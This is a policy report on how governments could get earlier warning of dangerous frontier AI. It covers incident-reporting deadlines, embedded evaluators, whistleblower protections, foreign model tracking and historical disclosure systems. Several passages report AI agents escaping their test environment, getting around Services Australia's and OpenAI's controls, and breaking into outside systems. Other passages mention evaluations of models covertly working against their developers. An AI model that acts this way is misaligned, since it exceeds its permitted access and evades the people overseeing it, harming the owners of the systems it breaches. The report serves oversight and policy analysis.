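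A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 days that OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If the breach had counted as a reportable incident and the reporting period had started on 12 August, California's deadline would have fallen on 27 August and the EU Code's five-day deadline on 17 August. If the New York and Illinois laws had also been in force, their deadlines would have fallen on 15 August. All of these dates are at least two weeks before OpenAI's email.

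The breach probably did not have to be reported under any of the state laws. Nobody was killed or injured, and no account suggests damage near $1 billion. The agent got around Services Australia's blocks, but the published accounts do not describe it as deceiving OpenAI. In Europe, the five-day deadline covers only serious breaches, and Services Australia first rated this one "low" in impact. Even Executive Order 14110 did not require incident reports. It might have produced earlier test results on the agent's skill at finding software flaws, but no information about the Australian breach.

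A report to an American state or the European Union would also have gone to the wrong government. California's emergency office may forward reports to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. Illinois has a similar list of permitted recipients. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include an Australian agency, but it is not required to. None of the duties in the table requires the developer to notify the owner of the system its model entered.

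OpenAI contacted the right organisation, but through an inbox that minister Katy Gallagher conceded was "looked at once a day" and attracted hoaxes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the manner of the notification unacceptable. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. A law requiring a named contact on each side would have avoided the inbox delay, and perhaps some of the days later spent deciding whom to tell.

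On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents, along with six cases. The Australian breach was not among them, probably because it affected a third party and so belonged on OpenAI's "Slow Track". Australian officials also wanted to control the timing, and the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The public heard about the breach a week later.

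### Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, the victim knew before the developer. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

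No reporting duty on OpenAI could have given Hugging Face earlier notice, because OpenAI didn't yet know what its agents were doing. Officials could have learned a little sooner who was responsible. Counting from 20 July, reports would have been due on 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August in California. California's was the only state deadline then in force, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in July, before that deadline.

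Lawyers could dispute whether the breach was a critical safety incident. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but had not told them to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was not designed to make them do so. But to meet the law's definition, they must also have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and exploiting a technical flaw to reach the internet is not obviously deception. The incident would also have to show a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

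California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer-protection statute. The available accounts of the suit do not mention a missed report under SB 53. This is only weak evidence that the reporting duty did not apply, since a state may sue on whichever claim is easier to prove.

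California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told state investigators about more than 80. These allegations are unproven, and not all of the incidents were necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found. If the figures are right, California learned about more than 50 incidents by investigating one that was already famous. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta also accused the company of failing to give detailed information about dozens of the incidents. Other states had to ask for information too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand for answers after the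 breach.

Officials could in principle have been warned earlier, because the agent entered the Medicare portal three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had noticed that breach at once and reported it within 72 hours, officials would have known by 21 June that one of its internal agents had broken into an outside system. They could then have asked how OpenAI isolated its other agents. But OpenAI did not find the breach until August, so a shorter deadline would not have helped without better monitoring inside the company. A later incident also suggests that better monitoring is needed. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

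### Why incidents are easier to report than capabilities

According to SB 53's legislative findings, incident reports are meant to help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. The requirement to report is much narrower than this purpose, because an ability that nobody has yet used to cause harm is not an incident.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. None of the 15-day, 72-hour or 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents would have applied, because nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived anyone. OpenAI announced the finding within a day anyway, but another company could have waited and not reported it as an incident.

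Incidents are easier to write into law than capabilities because an incident has a date and usually a victim. A 72-hour deadline can run from when engineers found the logs. Capabilities usually improve gradually across several versions of a model, and testers may disagree about what a score means. Legislators therefore use computing power as a substitute, since companies can measure it and know it early. But officials can learn from the EU's two-week notice that a large model is coming without hospitals or banks learning what to prepare for.

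The states' quarterly summaries come closer to capability reports, but their timing can vary by months. If Anthropic had completed an assessment of internal risk for Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day it gave the model to staff, the summary could have reached California as late as 24 May, almost seven weeks after the public announcement. It could also have arrived much earlier if the quarter ended in March. Even then, the summary might have been less useful than officials hoped, because it covers catastrophic risk from the company's own use of a model, and they mainly needed to know what attackers could do with similar abilities.

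Transparency reports contain relevant information, including the results of risk assessments, but a developer can wait until release to publish one. Giving a model to an outside company mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment under the state laws, so a developer can share a model with selected testers without publishing a report.

Mandatory capability reports would have drawbacks. Companies might run fewer tests if they had to report every alarming result to the government, and SB 53's wording about "any assessment" already gives them some reason to test less. Detailed reports would also be a target for theft. The legislators who wrote the three state laws seem to doubt that legislation can keep up with AI. In September they asked the companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could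 act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not see the pact as a replacement for government action.

The state laws require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Crossing a threshold could serve as the trigger for a capability report, but the laws don't require a developer to notify anyone promptly when this happens. The developer can wait for the next internal-risk summary or the model's release.

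New York may be able to change this without new legislation, because S. 8828 lets the state's office consider additional reporting requirements. A duty to report within 72 hours that a model had crossed a threshold would have covered Astra only if it also applied when a company could not rule out a crossing. Companies would still write their own thresholds, so a developer could report less by setting them higher or making them vaguer.

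## Information from outside evaluators, employees and intelligence agencies

Outside evaluators and a developer's own employees can also know what an unreleased model can do. The evaluators may have tested it, and the employees may have used it for weeks. Most developers abroad have no agreement with American or British testers, so officials have to follow their work through public research and intelligence agencies.

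### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The non-profit METR went further in a pilot that began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and approved which of these facts METR could disclose. METR can therefore know about unreleased models at several companies, perhaps before any official does.

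On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

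- monitoring of models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor or standard way of testing (Kumari, *US AI accord*). The outside auditors report to each company's board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord without telling the government what its models can do. AP found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

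### What the companies have done since

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to the Reuters text in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

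In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, OpenAI named its evaluators as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal, as four of the arrangements at the two companies show.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
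| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Limited to that task | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
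| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |

The last restriction matters most for early warning. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms do not mention government, so if Transluce finds something alarming in an internal model in December, the committee will hear about it but officials may not.

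OpenAI's pilots also differ in purpose from the capability tests that officials need. OpenAI says they focus on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and on safeguards. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Even if both groups had perfect access, a minister would not necessarily learn from this work that a new model was unusually good at hacking.

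METR has already published one report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November. It examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell how much they have to take on trust.

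Anthropic's reason makes sense for a public report, since competitors would read it, but is weaker for a confidential version restricted to officials with security clearances.

### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas AI companies choose their evaluators and, as AP points out, can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

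*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR's work at OpenAI will be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

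Some of the strictest terms concern conversations with OpenAI staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She spoke to NPR, whose article appears on HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its arrangements with them.

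Financial ties to a developer can also compromise an evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic's announcement says evaluators should not depend on the company financially, which is hard to reconcile with the Accenture arrangement.

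METR has shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to four companies' internal models is an obvious target. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team at Anthropic must keep its work secret even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

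More access helps only if evaluators have time to use it. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Evaluators can speak to officials about what they have already made public. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident on 30 September, five weeks after METR published its investigation. Officials can hear sooner only if the contract between evaluator and developer lets the evaluator brief them confidentially, by a set deadline and without the developer's approval.

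### Employees

An employee can contact an official without waiting for a contract or a publication date. But whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing, not people who report that a company has built a powerful new model.

In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated" (quoted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University). They also objected to broad confidentiality agreements. That year OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise the company, after it became public that people who refused to sign risked losing their shares.

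The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already overrides secrecy agreements in some cases. It lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's AI rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

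These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer outside these roles notices a dangerous ability in everyday work, only the state's general whistleblower law applies, and it mainly protects reports of legal violations.

Suppose a risk assessor at Anthropic had wanted to tell CISA in late February 2026 that Mythos Preview could break into major operating systems. As far as anyone knew, Anthropic had broken no law, so the trade-secrets exemption would not have applied. SB 53 would have covered the assessor's job, but the assessor would also have needed reasonable grounds to think that Anthropic's activities were dangerous. Anthropic could have answered that it was testing the model carefully and had not released it. The assessor might well have had no protection for giving CISA information it needed.

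The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people and bar companies from making them waive that protection. It would cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and of a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It still wouldn't clearly help the Anthropic employee, because the company was responding.

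CSET proposes a secure line that employees could use to tell CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, when a company breaks its stated commitments or threatens national security. CSET adds that financial rewards may be appropriate, since whistleblowers often damage their careers. The line would work best if developers also promised to report dangerous test results to the government. If a developer had promised to do so within a week and then kept quiet, an employee could report the broken promise without having to prove that the model posed a catastrophic risk.

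The European Union also ties its channel to breaches of the law. Since November 2025 the AI Office has run a confidential online tool that employees can use to report suspected violations of the AI Act.

A single employee's information is usually incomplete. Someone who sees an alarming score may not know that testers later found a fault in the test, that a newer checkpoint behaves differently, or that the company briefed officials the day before. Officials should therefore treat a tip as a reason to ask questions. Even a partial tip could be valuable if it gave them the name of an unreleased model.

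Employees can also attract attention by speaking publicly. AP reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after a relatively unknown Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. The resignation may not have caused the changes, since the government was also dealing with the Hugging Face incident. Hospitals and banks also can't learn what to fix from such a general warning.

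### What was knowable about DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek had made no promises to the US government and had no American employees to protect. Its R1 model still didn't come out of nowhere. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and anyone following the company in late 2024 could have seen it coming:

- On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known model of this type.
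- On 20 November, DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online. It claimed results on mathematics tests at the level of o1-preview and said that open-weight versions would follow.
- On 26 December, it released V3, the model on which it built R1, together with a technical report that included the low training cost.
- On 20 January 2025, it released R1 for anyone to download.

Officials therefore had two months of public notice that a Chinese company had a model of this kind and planned to give it away. They could not have known exactly how good the final version would be. The preview also gave no sign of the market reaction a week after the release, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in a day.

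Competitors were watching DeepSeek before the release. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that Anthropic had seen DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer "for over a year". He said this after the release, when he had an incentive not to seem surprised, but DeepSeek's own publications make the claim believable.

Outside evaluators gave no warning about R1. METR can test open-weight models without the developer's help, but it published its V3 results on 12 February 2025, more than three weeks after R1 came out. Its R1 results followed on 5 March. Each report came about six or seven weeks after the release of the model it covered. If a government team had tested V3 over the New Year, it could have told ministers before R1 appeared that DeepSeek was close to the frontier.

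### Watching developers abroad

Officials can roughly estimate how long they have before a new ability spreads by looking at how far other developers trail the leading American companies. Epoch AI puts the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at about four months, and UK AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months for hacking. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI sector is seven to eight months behind.

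These figures measure different things, and the planning date changes considerably depending on which one an official uses. The last column adds each lag to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | When a model like Mythos Preview would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models in general | 4 months | August 2026 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
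| DeepSeek | Its own V4 and the leading models | 3–6 months | July to October 2026 |
| Rosen and Covino | China's AI sector and the US frontier | 7–8 months | November to December 2026 |

DeepSeek has a commercial reason to make its lag look short. A cautious official would still plan for the earlier dates, because preparing too soon does less harm than preparing too late. Comparing released models can also understate or overstate the lag. American companies use their best models internally before release, so the true lag may be longer. Chinese companies may do the same, which would make it shorter.

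Rosen and Covino propose a dedicated unit to track rival countries' AI development more systematically. It would sit under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, and follow those countries' computing infrastructure, model capabilities, research pipelines, movements of technical talent and official strategy. ODNI would also work with CAISI and the national cyber director to list measurable signs that a foreign model was approaching a dangerous level. The proposal may be well received, since Trump has put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of his Super Intelligence Force.

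Intelligence agencies can photograph data centres by satellite and track researchers as they move between employers, but neither method reveals what a particular model can do. The agencies would need the model itself or good sources inside the company to learn that.

Secret collection would have revealed little more about R1, since the main signs were public. It would matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing, or kept their best models for internal use. Until then, the unit could start with cheaper work, such as reading Chinese technical papers as they appear and testing each important open-weight model within days of its release.

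## How earlier warning systems worked and failed

Officials relied on outsiders for warnings long before frontier AI. Researchers find flaws in software that governments use, pilots see near-collisions that no regulator witnesses, and a reactor can fail in a country whose leaders want to hide it. Five systems for passing on such warnings have records long enough to judge. They differ widely in who reports to whom and what protects the reporter.

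### Software flaws and the Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 a worm, or self-copying program, written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began spreading across the internet, which then mainly connected researchers. The first reports came at 9 pm, and by early morning the worm had infected thousands of computers, according to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO 1989). A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000. Newspapers reported about 6,000 out of 60,000, a figure that came from applying one university's estimate of its own infection rate to the whole network.

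The worm slowed computers by filling them with copies of itself but destroyed no files. Government staff played only a small part in the response. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted fixes by late the next night, and most sites were clear by Friday evening.

The response was still clumsy. People who found the worm did not know whom to tell, because nobody had agreed on this beforehand. Many sites disconnected from the internet, which stopped the infection but also cut them off from news of the fixes. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting fixes and had no specialist on site to judge which to trust. A review of the incident, now in the National Security Archive, recommended setting aside a bank of telephone lines to broadcast recorded instructions, since the fixes had travelled over the same network that the worm was attacking.

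Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency funded a permanent contact point, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a security problem could report it there, and its staff would work out who needed to know. GAO thought response centres like this were not enough. No organisation was responsible for security policy across the whole internet, so GAO wanted a group of federal agencies to set it.

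Learning of a flaw also did not ensure that it was repaired. More than a month after the worm, several software companies had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the two flaws it had used. Intruders later broke into other sites through another known flaw. In one case the vendor had never supplied the fix, and in another the site had the fix but had not installed it. One vendor explained that a single repair could require about 12 patches, because it sold several kinds of computer with several versions of the operating system. A contact point helps people learn of a problem sooner, but vendors must still write the fixes and sites must still install them.

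### How coordinated disclosure works

Over the next three decades, CERT/CC and others turned these improvised exchanges into coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a problem before telling the public. Manion (2018), who managed CERT/CC's vulnerability analysis at the time, described the usual steps to a Senate committee in *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*.

1. A researcher finds a flaw.
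2. The researcher reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. The recipient confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor prepares and tests a fix while everyone involved agrees on a date for going public.
5. They publish the flaw and the fix together.

Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet between the report and the publication, a period called an embargo. The researcher gets no immunity from the law, and in most countries nobody has to take part. The system works largely because the researcher can publish anyway if the vendor does nothing. CERT/CC normally waits 45 days before publishing, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally waits 90.

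Manion considers the process "largely a solved problem" when it involves one researcher and one vendor. It gets much harder when many companies use the same faulty component. Suppose 20 manufacturers build the same piece of software into their products and one has its fix ready in a week. Once it publishes the fix, attackers can study it and target customers of the other 19. If everyone waits for the slowest manufacturer, more people have to keep the secret for longer. Coordinators sometimes wait until shortly before the agreed date to tell a vendor whose policy is to publish quickly, but that vendor's customers then get their protection late.

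### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 researchers told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, in the design of most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. Wrong predictions leave traces in the processor's short-term memory, and an attacker can use these traces to work out someone else's passwords or encryption keys. The flaws were especially dangerous for cloud companies, whose customers share computers.

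The companies kept the flaws secret for about six months, which gave them time to prepare, and planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. The news got out on 3 January. SecurityWeek reported, based on the companies' letters to Congress, that none of the companies had told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, before that day. The officials responsible for warning hospitals and power companies therefore had no advance notice.

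Nobody seems to have hidden the flaws from the government on purpose. Google's parent company, Alphabet, let the chipmakers decide whether to report them, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. The Gazette reported that Intel said it had seen no need to tell US authorities because hackers had not used the flaws. Intel also said it had consulted CERT/CC's disclosure guide before reaching this view. It contacted US-CERT only after articles about the flaws had begun to circulate.

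Intel's reasoning is a poor basis for early warning because officials can prepare best before anyone has attacked. Several incident definitions in the state AI laws have the same weakness.

Meanwhile, Intel had told some of its large customers, which according to PubKGroup, a news service on government contracting, included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. PubKGroup calls it "a near certainty" that the Chinese government found out from them, but this is an inference about how Chinese companies deal with their government, and no public evidence confirms it. Even if neither company told the Chinese government, both knew about a flaw in American government computers before US-CERT did.

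The long embargo also failed to produce reliable fixes. An early Windows update let any user read protected memory and take full control of the computer, which was worse than the flaw it repaired. Other updates left some computers unable to start. Manion blames this partly on the complexity of the problem and partly on some companies having too little notice. Many of those outside the original group learned of the flaws from the news and had to work out what the flaws meant while customers were already asking about them.

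He calls the process "reasonably successful" but thinks the companies worried too much about leaks and told too few people. Existing guidance would have let them inform the US government earlier. He had an interest in saying so, as a coordinator whom they had left out, but he also gave the best available evidence on leaks. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told in confidence and none by the federal response centres. Information about the flaws had also begun to get out without the government's involvement, with public signs appearing in November 2017.

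Vendors also hesitated because a company that tells one government about a flaw has to explain itself to the others, which also buy and regulate its products. An intelligence agency might also use an unpatched flaw to spy. In May 2017, a month before the chipmakers heard about Spectre and Meltdown, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals. It used a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly kept secret for years, until someone stole its hacking tools. Manion suggests that vendors could choose governments they trust to keep a flaw secret and use the information only for defence. Microsoft already had such a programme, which told approved governments about flaws five days before publication. But Spectre and Meltdown became public six days before the planned date, so a warning on that schedule would have come a day after the news.

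The chairmen of two congressional committees later wrote to CERT/CC about its disclosure practices, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*. They were concerned, among other things, that vague wording could give companies and users a false sense of security.

### Sharing signs of attack

Coordinated disclosure deals with flaws that someone might exploit, but companies also need to hear about attacks that have already begun elsewhere. In May 1998 President Clinton issued a directive encouraging industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), and the banks had one by 1999. If a bank spots a wave of fraudulent emails, it sends the details to the centre, which can remove the bank's name before passing them on. Other banks can then block the emails without learning which competitor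 was the target.

Companies were more reluctant to share such details with the government because they worried that regulators or journalists would get hold of them, or that cooperating with competitors would break antitrust law. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to address these fears. The law covers voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators", technical signs of an attack such as an internet address used by hackers, and "defensive measures" against such attacks. According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025), the law also lets companies monitor their own networks for threats even where other laws might forbid it, and protects them from lawsuits over that monitoring.

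A company that follows the rules of CISA 2015 keeps its legal privilege over what it shares, and the government treats its commercial information as confidential. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also lists an exemption from antitrust law and the law's precedence over conflicting state laws.

CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency, started a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. Members' computers send it indicators and receive everyone else's in real time. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives its record:

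| Year | Participating organisations | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general had already criticised the decline up to 2022 in a 2024 report. Much of the 93 per cent fall in shared indicators happened because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about moving data into the system. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, CISA also stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation. One major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. The inspector general tried to interview CISA's senior leaders about why they had stopped promoting it, but never managed to.

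The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, which joined that March and contributed 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all members and 83 per cent of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been at most about 2.3 million. If the company left, the service would shrink as abruptly as it did in 2022.

The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information. For the 2025 review, auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. Those ten found the service useful, but participants who had stopped paying attention to it were unlikely to answer. Members of another CISA partnership with industry told Politico that it was slow to act on their tips and had too few technical experts.

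GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), however, found that policies and actions under the law had contributed positively to sharing, and the automated service is only one of the channels the law protects. Wiley Rein credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. The FBI praised its cooperation with companies in that case, but the companies might have cooperated without the law.

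The law was in force throughout the collapse of 2020 to 2022, so a lack of legal protection cannot explain it. Companies may need protection before they will share anything, but they also need to know that the channel exists and see some benefit from using it.

The protection is now uncertain. The law expired on 30 September 2025 and was not in force during that autumn's government shutdown. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and in February extended it to 30 September 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) and Wiley Rein. The February extension applied retroactively, which helped companies that had kept sharing during the lapse, but they could not have counted on it. A further stopgap keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026.

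The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law through 2035, and 35 business associations want to keep that provision (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). Banks and utilities are among the industries asking for it (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up renewal over free-speech concerns (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, started the process for a vote on a package that may include the defence bill. The text was still under negotiation (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

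Another lapse in the law would also affect AI. The business groups say that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on its protections. But the law was written for attacks and flaws, so it fits a software flaw that a model has found much better than it fits a test score showing that the model is good at finding flaws.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

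The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started collecting reports of such close calls in 1975. Pilots were wary, since the FAA could suspend their licences for the mistakes they were supposed to report. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, to receive the reports instead, and NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The FAA pays for most of it, but NASA has no power to punish a pilot and does not tell the FAA who filed a report.

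Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use the system. Safety analysts read each report and may call the author with questions. They remove names and other identifying details and send back a stamped slip, the author's only proof of filing. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA or the airport. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database.

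An FAA rule forbids the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. The author also gets limited immunity if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way. Suppose a pilot climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude and a controller reports it. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

- the pilot filed a report within ten days of the mistake, or of learning about it;
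- the mistake was not deliberate, and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

These terms give people a personal reason to report quickly, without protecting the worst conduct. The system has collected more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed an author's identity. The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. A sudden increase may mean a hazard has grown, or only that an airline has reminded its staff to report. NASA also does not independently check most of the reports.

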